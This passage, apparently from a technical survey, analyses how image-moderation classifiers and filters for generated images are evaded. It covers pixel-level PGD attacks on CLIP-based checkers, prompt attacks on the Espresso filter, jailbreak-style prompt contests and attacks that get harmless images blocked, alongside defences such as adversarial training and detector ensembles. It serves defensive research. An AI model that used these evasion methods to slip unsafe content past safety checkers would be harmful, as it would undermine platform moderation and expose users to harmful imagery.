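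The categories also need different amounts of augmentation. Recolouring made OpenAI's moderation service reverse at most 8% of its "unsafe" verdicts on pornographic images, but up to 35% on UnsafeBench. The service reversed 14% to 21% on a collection of memes, whose meaning often depends on words printed in the picture. Alecci and colleagues tested these services without retraining them, so the figures show where altered copies are most needed but not how much training on those copies would help.

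Two mistakes in augmentation can cause overblocking. The first is altering only the unsafe images. If every blurred image in the training set is unsafe, the checker can learn to treat blur as a sign of danger, so the safe images need the same alterations. The second is altering an image so heavily, for example with heavy noise or repainting, that its label is no longer correct. Qu and colleagues kept only 17 of their 40 photographs after checking the copies for changed content, so someone has to check a sample of the copies before reusing the original labels.

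Augmentation covers only the cases the developer foresaw. Most checkers do better on web images than on generated ones, but MultiHeaded, trained only on generated images, scored 0.533 on generated images of violence and 0.247 on violent images from the web. An attacker can also combine alterations, and a checker that copes with each one separately may fail on a pair. Seven alterations make 21 possible pairs, even before anyone varies their strength or order.

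A more fundamental limit is that the formula averages over random alterations, while an attacker looks for the worst one. The conventional checkers in UnsafeBench already withstood random noise almost perfectly, so training them on more of it would have corrected almost nothing, yet PGD defeated them with the same perturbation budget.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average over random alterations with a search for the worst allowed change:

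$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x + \Delta x),\, y\big)$$

The inner part of the formula is an attack. For each training image, the developer runs a method such as PGD against the current checker to find the change $\Delta x$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked image with its correct label. The two steps alternate, so each new version of the checker is trained on attacks made against it. A fixed set of adversarial images would not be an adequate substitute, because the checker could learn to recognise those particular images.

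Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps per image takes roughly eleven times the usual computation. Only the developer needs the extra computation, since the finished checker runs as fast as before.

Many checkers take their features from CLIP, so researchers have applied this training to CLIP's image encoder, which then serves every head built on top of it. Croce and colleagues compared two ways to do it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs labelled images. Let $f(x)$ be the encoder's embedding of image $x$, and let $c_k$ be the text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for category $k$. The encoder's score for that category is $s_k(x) = \cos(f(x), c_k)$, and the loss for an image whose correct category is $y$ is

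$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x+\Delta x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k(x+\Delta x)}}$$

The numerator grows when the attacked image stays close to the phrase for its correct category. The denominator adds up the closeness to all $K$ categories, so the fraction is the correct category's share of the total. The negative logarithm turns a small share into a large loss. Training therefore keeps an attacked photograph of a dog closer to "dog" than to the other categories.

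FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new encoder $f$ on the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert \Delta x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x) - f(x + \Delta x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Training reduces the squared distance between the untouched image's embedding from before training, which serves as a fixed target, and the attacked image's current embedding. The attack is the change within the allowed budget that makes this distance largest.

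This is why an operator can swap a FARE encoder into an existing system. Suppose that after training the worst distance for some image is $\eta$. Making no change at all is also within the budget, so the new embedding of the untouched image lies within $\eta$ of the old one too. A linear head with weights $w$ scores an image as $w \cdot f(x)$, and for every allowed change

$$\big| w \cdot f(x+\Delta x) - w \cdot f_{\text{orig}}(x) \big| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \eta$$

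If the old score was further from the threshold than that, no allowed change can reverse the verdict, and the operator can keep the old head. The same holds for stored concept embeddings, because the text encoder has not changed. But nobody knows $\eta$ exactly for a new image, and small shifts can matter. A difference of 0.01 is enough to block a picture in the Stable Diffusion filter, so an operator who swapped its encoder would have to set new thresholds.

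TeCoA gives no such protection to concepts outside its training categories, so the encoder may stop distinguishing between them. Croce and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories, and then tested them on unaltered pornographic images. With one common version of CLIP, the original encoder identified 92.6% of them, the FARE encoder 94.8% and the TeCoA encoder only 32.2%.

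### A test on sexual content

The same team tested whether robust encoders, which they call R-CLIP, make a sexual-content detector harder to evade. They trained the encoders with a budget of 4/255 for two passes over ImageNet. The detector stored 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images, and gave each new image the class of the most similar stored image. The suggestive class served as a buffer for doubtful cases.

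The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, twice the training budget, and knew the encoder but not the stored images. This grey-box setting is realistic because anyone can download CLIP, while the operator's stored images stay private. For each unsafe image, the attacker chose 16 safe images of their own and moved the unsafe image's embedding toward theirs in 200 steps. The table gives results for the version of CLIP that the team used in its main comparisons. In the last two columns, the attacker instead tried to make safe images look pornographic.

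| Encoder | Unsafe images caught, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, attacked | Safe images labelled pornographic, unaltered | Safe images labelled pornographic, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| R-CLIP, trained with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 7.2% | 34.2% |
| R-CLIP, trained with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 16.8% | 32.4% |

With FARE, the detector caught as many unaltered unsafe images as before, and it still caught three quarters of them under an attack that almost completely defeated ordinary CLIP. This is much better evidence than PerspectiveVision offers, because FARE's training targeted this kind of attack and the team checked on another task that its attacks worked properly.

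However, the share of harmless images that the detector labelled pornographic also rose, from 4.0% to 7.2%. The test set is small, so some of the difference could be chance, but three extra percentage points would be a serious problem for a large service. Attacks on safe images also matter, though less. A third of them still succeeded against R-CLIP, so on a platform that screens uploads, someone could alter another person's harmless picture to get it blocked.

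An attacker who knew the stored images could probably do better. Similar knowledge helped against LAION's detector, which caught 28.2% of attacked unsafe images when the attacker knew its CLIP encoder but not the head on top, and none when the attacker knew both. Croce and colleagues did not give the stored images to the attacker of their own detector, so the 75.0% figure applies only while these images stay secret. The team also joined R-CLIP to LAION's detector, and the combination caught more attacked images but wrongly blocked more safe ones.

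The R-CLIP detector did even better in a second experiment, on images of guns, where it caught 92.4% of the attacked ones, compared with 9.9% for ordinary CLIP. But those images came from ImageNet's training set, which the team had also used to train R-CLIP, so the result probably overstates how well the encoder would do on new images.

### What a pixel budget leaves out

Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 does not guarantee robustness even to simple recolouring, let alone to a new pose, a crowded scene or a painted style. Converting an image to grey lowers the red value of a pure red pixel by 179 steps, more than 22 times that budget, although anyone can still recognise the picture. Users can produce these larger changes by writing prompts.

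The protection also weakens when only the type of change differs from training. Croce and colleagues trained R-CLIP against changes limited at each pixel, then tested it against changes limited in total size. In a task where a model picks which of two images looks more like a third, the FARE encoder scored 90.6% on unaltered images, 74.3% under the type of attack used in training and 66.1% under the other type. On a harder set of small image patches, the scores were 74.0%, 19.0% and 6.0%.

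Earlier research found that robust models, like people, rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary models do. If this holds for a moderation checker, adversarial training might also help with painted nudity, where the shapes stay the same but the textures change. The experiments on R-CLIP did not test painted images, so this remains a guess, but an operator could easily check it on the baseline set.

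General accuracy fell in most cases. The table shows how the training affected CLIP's recognition of ordinary objects, first in unaltered images and then under attack at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| R-CLIP, trained with FARE | 62.6% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
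| R-CLIP, trained with TeCoA | 67.1% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

FARE lowered classification accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on the 13 other datasets. The detector for sexual content avoided a loss this large, probably because CLIP can easily tell pornography from neutral pictures. A checker that must also recognise extremist symbols or signs of self-harm depends on finer distinctions, so the drop in general classification is a better guide to how much accuracy it would lose. An operator should rerun the baseline separately for each category before replacing the encoder.

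Whether pixel attacks are worth defending against also depends on what attackers can find out about the checker. An attacker without access to it can build the change on a substitute model and hope it also fools the checker. Alecci and colleagues build on two earlier studies of such attacks, including Marchiori and colleagues' *DUMB and DUMBer* (2025), which examines whether adversarial training is worthwhile in the real world. They summarise the studies as finding that these attacks become much less effective when the substitute and the target differ in training data, architecture or class balance, while simple alterations still work. An operator with a secret, custom-built checker should therefore probably put augmentation first. An operator who uses an unmodified public CLIP encoder lacks that protection, because attackers can get an exact copy of the encoder.

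### Espresso and attacks through prompts

None of this addresses the user of a hosted generator, who controls only the prompt. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, designed a filter for that case. Like the Stable Diffusion checker, Espresso compares a finished picture's CLIP embedding with a stored phrase for something unacceptable, $c_u$. Unlike it, Espresso also compares the picture with a phrase for an acceptable counterpart, $c_a$, and combines the two similarities into one score:

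$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,[\cos(f(x),\, c_u) - \cos(f(x),\, c_a)]}}$$

The filter blocks the picture when $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The score depends only on the difference between the picture's similarities to the forbidden and acceptable phrases. The beach picture had a similarity of 0.185 to "nude", so if its similarity to the acceptable phrase were 0.21, it would score about 0.08 and pass easily. An attacker can get past the Stable Diffusion checker by lowering the similarity to the forbidden phrases. Lowering both similarities equally doesn't change the Espresso score, so the attacker has to lower the similarity to the forbidden phrase relative to the acceptable one.

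The choice of phrase affects what the filter blocks. For nudity, the team first considered "clothed" as the counterpart but chose "clean" instead, because "clothed" made the filter block acceptable pictures with a little bare skin. The counterpart for violence is "peaceful", and for hateful content it is "loving". Vague phrases can make the filter block many harmless pictures. Das and colleagues also used Espresso to block copyrighted characters, and with the single word "Nemo" it replaced many unrelated pictures. The delivered pictures scored 0.37 on how well they matched harmless prompts, where 1 is ideal. In a separate validation run with "Nemo fish", the score was 0.97.

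The team then fine-tuned CLIP to pull the two concepts further apart. For unsafe content the loss has five parts:

$$L = L_{c}(x_a, p_a) + L_{c}(x_u, p_u) - L_{c}(x_u, p_a) - L_{c}(x_a, p_u) - D(p_u, p_a)$$

Here $x_a$ and $p_a$ are acceptable pictures and prompts, and $x_u$ and $p_u$ are unacceptable ones. The contrastive loss $L_c$ is small when pictures and prompts match. The first two terms keep each picture near prompts of its own kind, which preserves ordinary accuracy, and the next two push it away from prompts of the opposite kind. The last term, $D$, is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of the two sets of prompts, and subtracting it from the loss pushes the two sets apart. Ten prompts of each kind, with one picture per prompt, were enough for training. Das and colleagues compare this to adversarial training because it widens the margin around the decision boundary,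 but the loss doesn't include a search for the worst change, and the training set contains no attacked pictures.

The researchers tested Espresso against MultiHeaded, which they retrained with its developers' code and data. The unsafe pictures came from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to elicit unsafe images, and the harmless ones from 200 captions of everyday photographs. The attacker had a full copy of the generator and the filter but could submit only prompts, which is the right threat model for a hosted service. The team used five attacks and adapted existing ones to account for the defence. The table gives each filter's average miss rate without an attack, its worst miss rate across the five attacks, and the share of harmless pictures it blocked.

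| Concept | Missed, no attack: MultiHeaded / Espresso | Missed, worst attack: MultiHeaded / Espresso | Harmless pictures blocked: MultiHeaded / Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% / 14% | 95% / 40% | 1% / 1% |
| Violence | 90% / 20% | 91% / 38% | 1% / 8% |
| Disturbing | 89% / 53% | 100% / 70% | 1% / 1% |
| Hateful | 100% / 42% | 100% / 37% | 1% / 6% |

Espresso did better than MultiHeaded in every category, with and without attacks, but MultiHeaded was a weak baseline because it was trained on only 776 pictures, 35 of them hateful. Under the worst attack in each category, Espresso still missed 37% to 70% of unsafe pictures, which is too many for a checker working alone. It also blocked more harmless pictures for violence and hate.

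Some of the misses may have been harmless pictures, because the study treated pictures from unacceptable prompts as unacceptable, and such prompts often produce harmless ones. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that models produce an unsafe image between 16% and 51% of the time when users deliberately mislead them. A filter that blocked every picture from these prompts would have scored perfectly on them, so part of Espresso's advantage could come from blocking harmless pictures.

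In the hateful row, Espresso missed fewer pictures under the worst attack than with no attack, so the attacks did not really test it in that category. The adapted attacks adjusted the embedding of the prompt, while the filter reads the embedding of the finished picture. An attacker who optimised against the filter's actual score might do better. Das and colleagues showed that Espresso holds up better than an older filter against several known attacks, but not that it is robust to an attack designed specifically for it.

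They also prove a guarantee. Suppose an attacker could add noise $\delta$ directly to a picture's embedding. A cosine changes by at most $1/\lVert f(x) \rVert$ per unit of noise, the score's slope limits how much of that reaches $g$, and the noise can shorten the embedding along the way. Together these facts imply that Espresso's verdict on a blocked picture cannot change as long as

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \frac{2m}{100 + 2m}\,\lVert f(x) \rVert$$

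where $m$ is the distance between $g(x)$ and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, $m$ is at most 0.5, so even for a picture that Espresso blocks with complete confidence the guarantee covers noise of only about 1% of the embedding's length. It also says nothing about how far a new prompt moves the embedding, which can easily be further than that.

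## Combining several different detectors

Under the worst attacks, Espresso missed more than a third of the unsafe pictures in every category, so an operator might run another detector alongside it. Researchers call a group of models combined to make one decision an ensemble. A new detector helps only if it catches unsafe pictures that the others miss, and it usually adds false alarms.

### Rules for reaching one verdict

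Suppose there are $k$ detectors. Detector $j$ gives image $x$ a score $s_j(x)$ and flags the image when the score exceeds a threshold $t_j$. An OR-rule blocks the image if any detector flags it, which amounts to checking whether

$$\max_j\,[s_j(x)-t_j] > 0$$

A majority vote blocks the image when more than half of the detectors flag it. A weighted score drops the separate thresholds and blocks the image when

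$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,s_j(x) > t$$

The weights $w_j$ reflect how much to trust each detector. The operator fits them on labelled images that no detector was trained on, because a detector that had memorised some of the images would get too much weight.

An OR-rule blocks an input if any of its detectors flags it, so it misses no more than its best detector but raises at least as many false alarms as its worst. One detector that raises too many false alarms can therefore ruin the combination. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of models that screen text combined with pictures or sound, includes a test that replaces all the harmful content with meaningless filler. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, flagged 87% of these inputs on average. An OR-rule containing it would block at least that many.

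A majority vote prevents a single faulty detector from blocking harmless images, but it also lets through harmful images that only one detector flags. With a weighted score, several moderate detector scores can together block an image even if none reaches its own detector's threshold, and low scores from the other detectors can outweigh a high score from a detector with a small weight.

### The arithmetic for independent detectors

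Let every detector miss a share $m$ of unsafe pictures and wrongly flag a share $a$ of harmless ones, and suppose for now that their errors are independent. A harmless picture passes the OR-rule only if all $k$ detectors pass it, which happens with probability $(1-a)^k$. An unsafe picture gets through only if all $k$ miss it. So

$$\text{false alarms} = 1-(1-a)^k, \qquad \text{misses} = m^k$$

When $a$ is small, the false alarm rate is close to $ka$. A majority vote of three goes wrong when two or three members do. If each has an error rate $e$, the vote's error rate is

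$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3 = 3e^2-2e^3$$

The table uses invented detectors that each miss 20% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

| Combination | Unsafe pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 2.0% |
| OR-rule, two detectors | 4% | 4.0% |
| OR-rule, three detectors | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| OR-rule, five detectors | 0.03% | 9.6% |
| Majority vote of three | 10.4% | 0.1% |

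A majority vote reduces both kinds of error only while each detector is wrong less than half the time, and under attack that condition often fails. LAION's detector missed 71.8% of attacked unsafe images in the grey-box test by Croce and colleagues. A majority vote of three independent detectors with that miss rate would miss 81%, while an OR-rule would miss 37%.

Equal votes also work badly when the detectors differ in quality. The three checkers that Leng and colleagues compared with human labels agreed with them on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of images. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time, worse than the best checker alone. For independent votes, the best weight for a detector that is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. These weights are 0.36, 1.02 and 2.11, so the two weaker checkers together could never outvote the strongest.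 It makes sense to set separate weights for each content category, since the weakest of the three, Stable Diffusion's filter, looks only for sexual content.

Majority votes are better suited to labelling training data, where a wrong "safe" and a wrong "unsafe" do similar damage. *ProGuard* (2025), which introduced a safety model for text and images, used three models to label each training example and kept the majority's answer. These labels agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

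### What shared errors do to the gain

Detectors rarely err independently. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two detectors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same pictures. The chance that both miss an unsafe picture is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $m$ at 20%, both detectors miss 4% of unsafe pictures if they are independent, 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and 20% at a correlation of 1, where the second detector adds nothing. The same formula applies to false alarms. Two detectors that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless pictures together block 4.0% of them if independent, 3.0% at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.0% at a correlation of 1. The ideal second detector would miss different unsafe pictures from the first but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

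Four of the five conventional checkers in UnsafeBench take their features from CLIP, which gives their errors a common source. Suppose several heads use the same encoder $f$, and an attacker alters an unsafe picture $x$ so that its embedding nearly matches that of a harmless picture $y$:

$$f(x+\Delta x) \approx f(y)$$

Every head then gives the altered picture roughly the score it gives $y$, however different the heads or their training images are. Two such checkers might make quite different mistakes on ordinary pictures and still fail together under attack. An operator who measures how correlated their mistakes are only on ordinary pictures would overestimate the protection from combining them.

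Adding more members does not solve this. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that a majority vote of independently failing models fails exponentially less often as the group grows, and gives similar bounds for groups with limited correlation. The variance of the share of models that fail shows why the limit matters. If each of $k$ models fails with probability $p$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, that variance is

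$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)\rho\right]$$

As the group of detectors grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks and the second approaches $\rho$, so beyond a certain size, adding detectors changes almost nothing.

Published tests give some idea of how often real models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 language models vote on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. Legal questions are very different from image moderation, but Qu and colleagues found something similar there. Q16 and GPT-4V passed the same 58 hateful images, including a tattooed swastika, even though Q16 is a small classifier built on CLIP and GPT-4V is a large vision-language model.

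An operator has to compare detectors' verdicts image by image to see how much their misses overlap, because separate miss rates don't show this. On 1,000 pornographic images, Alecci and colleagues found that OpenAI's service missed 88, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. If those misses were independent, an OR-rule over all three services would almost certainly miss none. If all three services missed the same 15 images, the rule would do no better than Google's service alone.

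### LAION's detector joined to R-CLIP

Croce and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on an OR-rule for unsafe images. They combined LAION's detector, a small head on ordinary CLIP, with their adversarially trained R-CLIP detector, which compares an image with stored examples. Because LAION's detector returns only "safe" or "unsafe", they left out the suggestive class that R-CLIP had used as a buffer, which makes R-CLIP's figures higher than in the three-class test. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and knew both encoders, but not LAION's head or the stored images.

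| Detector | Safe images passed, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, unaltered | Unsafe images caught, attacked | Safe images passed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| R-CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| Either one flags the image | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% | 9.3% |

Adding R-CLIP to LAION's detector raised the share of attacked unsafe images caught from 28.2% to 91.0%, but it also raised the share of harmless images wrongly blocked from 1.8% to 10.4%. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the two detectors' separate false-alarm rates add up to at most 9.6%. The figures therefore can't reliably show how far the false alarms overlap.

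The team calls 91.0% a lower bound because of how they attacked the pair. They attacked each detector separately, which produced two altered copies of every unsafe image, and counted the image as caught if either detector flagged its own copy. A real attacker has to submit a single copy that fools both. Writing $D_j(x)$ for detector $j$'s score minus its threshold, and letting $\Delta x$ range over all changes within the budget,

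$$\min_{\Delta x}\,\max_j\, D_j(x+\Delta x) \;\ge\; \max_j\,\min_{\Delta x}\, D_j(x+\Delta x)$$

If one detector still flags the image after the attacker's best change against it, the pair catches every altered copy. The pair can also catch every altered copy when neither detector does so alone, because a change that fools one may not fool the other. A joint attack with the same knowledge should therefore do no better than separate attacks on each detector.

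That reasoning only covers attackers with the same limited knowledge. When Croce and colleagues attacked LAION's detector with full access to its head, it caught none of the unsafe images. Anyone can download that head, so an operator should assume that attackers have it. The pair is then only guaranteed to catch what R-CLIP catches alone, which is 82.8% of unsafe images as long as the stored images stay secret. The team did not test the R-CLIP detector against an attacker who also has the stored images.

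For safe images, by contrast, an attacker needs to fool only one detector to get another person's harmless picture blocked, so attacking each detector separately is already the right test. The pair passed 9.3% of attacked safe images, while R-CLIP alone passed 56.4%. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks of this kind on four vision-language guard models. Each detector added to an OR-rule gives these attackers another target, which matters on platforms that screen uploads.

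When R-CLIP and LAION's detector are combined, most of the robustness comes from R-CLIP. Adding LAION's detector to R-CLIP raised the share of attacked images caught by 8 points and the share of safe images wrongly blocked by under 3 points. Adding R-CLIP to LAION's detector raised these shares by 63 points and nearly 9 points, but raised the share of unaltered unsafe images caught by only 0.2 points. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were unsafe, adding R-CLIP to LAION's detector would block about 850 more harmless images. It would also catch about 63 more unsafe images if attackers had altered all 100, and probably no more if they had altered none.

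Croce and colleagues consider this loss of safe images acceptable because they are thinking of dataset filtering, where wrongly removing a picture does little harm. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, made the same choice for an open training set of 104 million images. They removed a picture if any of three detectors of sexual content flagged it, accepting some false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. This removed 1.19 million pictures, about 1% of those that reached the step. One detector, Falcon, removed many that were only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe, and the pictures just above the cut-off of Bumble's detector included sculptures and paintings. To check for misses, the team inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a few known unsafe images and found no further harmful content. A public image service would find false alarms harder to accept, because each one is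 a refusal that a user sees.

### The usual pair, Q16 and NudeNet

Researchers who evaluate image generators commonly count a picture as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for this pair across all UnsafeBench categories except spam, which it doesn't cover. GPT-4V scored 0.709 across all 11 categories. The small classifiers come fairly close and cost far less to run, though the team concluded that the pair needs improvement.

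Combining NudeNet with Q16 mainly adds coverage. NudeNet detects nudity and Q16 covers most of the other categories, so usually only one detector works in any one category. An attacker who wants a violent picture, for example, has only Q16 to get past. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Stable Diffusion pictures, NudeNet found 56.9% of nude images and Q16 only 5.8%. Even if their misses were independent, the pair would find just 59%.

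Researchers still use NudeNet and Q16 together. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Q16 as a lightweight second signal that complements NudeNet, and sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a higher threshold of 0.8 to reduce false alarms, and applies NudeNet only to prompts meant to produce nudity and Q16 only to six other categories. This keeps Q16's false alarms out of the nudity results. Researchers can separate the detectors this way because they know each test prompt's category in advance. An operator screening real requests has to run both detectors on every image and accept false alarms from both.

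### Which differences between detectors help

Two detectors with different encoders make a better pair than two heads on the same encoder, but different encoders alone are not enough. Croce and colleagues also tested DreamSim, which combines features from three ordinary encoders, two from the CLIP family plus DINO. DreamSim caught 95.6% of unaltered unsafe images, more than ordinary CLIP did. When the attack targeted all three encoders together, DreamSim caught only 5.4%, about the same as ordinary CLIP's 4.2%. DreamSim merges features into one similarity score instead of using an OR-rule, but the result suggests that adding architectures does not by itself make a checker robust. R-CLIP was a useful partner for LAION's detector mainly because its encoder was robust.

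Detectors that look unrelated can share mistakes because of their training data. According to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), the labels on the 160,000 images used to pre-train NudeNet came from Yahoo's classifier of sexual content. NudeNet's developers later trained it further on their own data, but it may well have kept some of Yahoo's mistakes, so Yahoo's own model would be a doubtful choice to pair with it. Bumble's detector is a more promising choice because it was trained on private data from the company's dating app. Pairing a detector trained on photographs with one trained on generated pictures makes sense too, since each tends to be weak where the other is strong.

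NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's filter are worth combining because NudeNet looks for body parts while the filter assesses the whole image at once, which gives them different weaknesses. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet often missed body parts that were small or of poor quality, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter tended to pass images with complex content. Both could still miss a small naked figure in a crowded scene, so an operator should include such images in the test set.

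Adding detectors increases the computation needed to screen each image. Several heads on one CLIP encoder add little, because the encoder does nearly all the computing and runs only once, while separate encoders each need their own pass. An OR-rule can stop as soon as one detector flags an image, but this saves little when most images are harmless, because those have to go through every detector.

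Before adding a detector, the operator can run it on the baseline images that the existing checker passed, to measure the share of missed unsafe images it catches and the share of harmless ones it would newly block. The operator should then lower the existing checker's threshold until it blocks as many harmless images as the combination would. If the existing checker alone now catches as many unsafe images as the combination, the new detector isn't worth adding.

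### Ensembles of weak defences

Combining several weak detectors does not necessarily produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three detectors that other researchers had designed to spot images altered to fool a classifier. The combined system rejected an image if any detector flagged it, and the attacker knew everything about the system. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the total change needed to fool the classifier was 0.11 without any detector and 0.18 with all three. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of such a photograph, 0.18 averages less than one step out of 255 per value, which is still invisible.

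An OR-rule takes the maximum of several detectors' scores, and an attacker can minimise that maximum directly instead of beating the detectors one after another. He et al. also found that an image altered to fool one detector often fooled the others, which made the attack easier.

They tested two other combinations whose members were meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses, and adaptive attacks beat both with small changes to the images. One of them, a group of specialist classifiers, increased the change needed by 81% on images of handwritten digits. So combining detectors can force an attacker to make larger changes, but those changes may still be invisible. These experiments tested detectors of tampering. A content checker has an easier task in one respect, because the forbidden content is visible in the altered picture.

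Later research has not settled how far the finding extends. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three weak defences are rarely enough against every kind of attack, but that many diverse ones can complement each other. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks for an ensemble whose members each see a differently transformed image, and found it less robust than expected. *CARE* (2024) reviewed the evidence for security applications and called it unclear whether ensembles help. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a newer ensemble that had done well against a standard set of strong attacks. Its developers had greatly overestimated its robustness because their tests failed to find image changes that fooled it.

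A more promising approach is to train the members to fail differently. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including penalising members for responding to pixel changes in similar ways. However, hardening each member can make the group more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limited how strongly each model's output could react to small input changes. Each model became more robust on its own, but attacks carried over between them more often and the ensemble performed worse. An operator who builds two detectors on R-CLIP encoders should check for this. The rule for combining members also matters. *CEAR* (2026), working on general image classifiers, found that an optimised average did best when the members were confident and the changes small, while fixed weights held up better against larger changes.

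None of these studies used image moderators, and Croce and colleagues did not attack their pair jointly. The best evidence on combined moderators facing prompts comes from *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a public contest that invited people to write harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The researchers ran the submitted pictures through seven classifiers, each built for a particular harm, and combined them with an OR-rule, flagging a picture if any classifier gave a probability above 50%.

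Five trained raters also judged each picture. Together, the seven classifiers missed 14% of the pictures that the raters considered unsafe and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary requests is probably lower, because contestants had submitted all of these pictures as harmful and the safe ones were those where the raters disagreed. The miss rate is harder to excuse, because the contestants were trying to get unsafe pictures out of the generators, not to fool these classifiers.

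## Using a vision-language model as moderator

The contest's OR-rule needed seven classifiers because each covered one kind of harm, and an operator who wanted to forbid something new would have had to train an eighth. A single vision-language model can cover all of these harms.

### From picture to verdict

The moderator's image encoder splits the picture into small patches and turns them into embeddings. A small network then converts these into the format the language model uses for words, so the model processes the picture like extra words alongside the prompt. LLaVA, for example, connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model LLaMA.

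The prompt contains the policy. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* uses a short prompt that introduces the model as a policy expert, gives a single policy, such as a ban on explicit or graphic sexual acts, and asks for an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No".

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. ShieldGemma 2 uses those probabilities to calculate a score. If $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", the score is

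$$\frac{p_Y^{1/T}+\alpha}{p_Y^{1/T}+p_N^{1/T}+2\alpha}$$

where the developer sets the constants $T$ and $\alpha$. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a score of 0.67. The constant $\alpha$ matters when neither word is likely. Suppose the model was about to write something else, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.01 and "No" 0.001. Without $\alpha$ the score would be 0.91, which looks confident. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is 0.52.

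The operator blocks the image when the score exceeds a threshold. In Google's tests, taking the more likely word instead lowered F1 by only 0.8%, so the score is mainly useful for adjusting the balance between missed images and false alarms. Each request covers one policy, but the operator can store the processed image and reuse it for the next policy.

Other moderators also name the violated category and give a reason. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trains its moderator to return a rating, a category and a rationale, in that order. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a moderator that can add a reason of up to 30 words after its verdict. Language models generate text in order, so a reason that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it.

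A moderator's reasoning may have little effect on its verdict, even when the model writes the reasoning first. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) made a moderator write its reasoning again, and the verdict changed for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs. Explanations can help staff who handle appeals, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

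### Training on labelled examples

General vision-language models often recognise what an image shows without applying the policy to it. On Helff and colleagues' test set, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA caught 29.2% of unsafe images. After fine-tuning on 4,571 examples, the same model caught 91.4%.

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct answer more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A long explanation can then dominate the training, although only the verdict decides whether the user gets the image. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each token $y_t$ a weight $w_t$ and minimised

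$$\frac{\sum_t -\,w_t \log p(y_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

with larger weights for the tokens that state the verdict. Raising those weights improved accuracy at first, but the model overfitted when they became too large.

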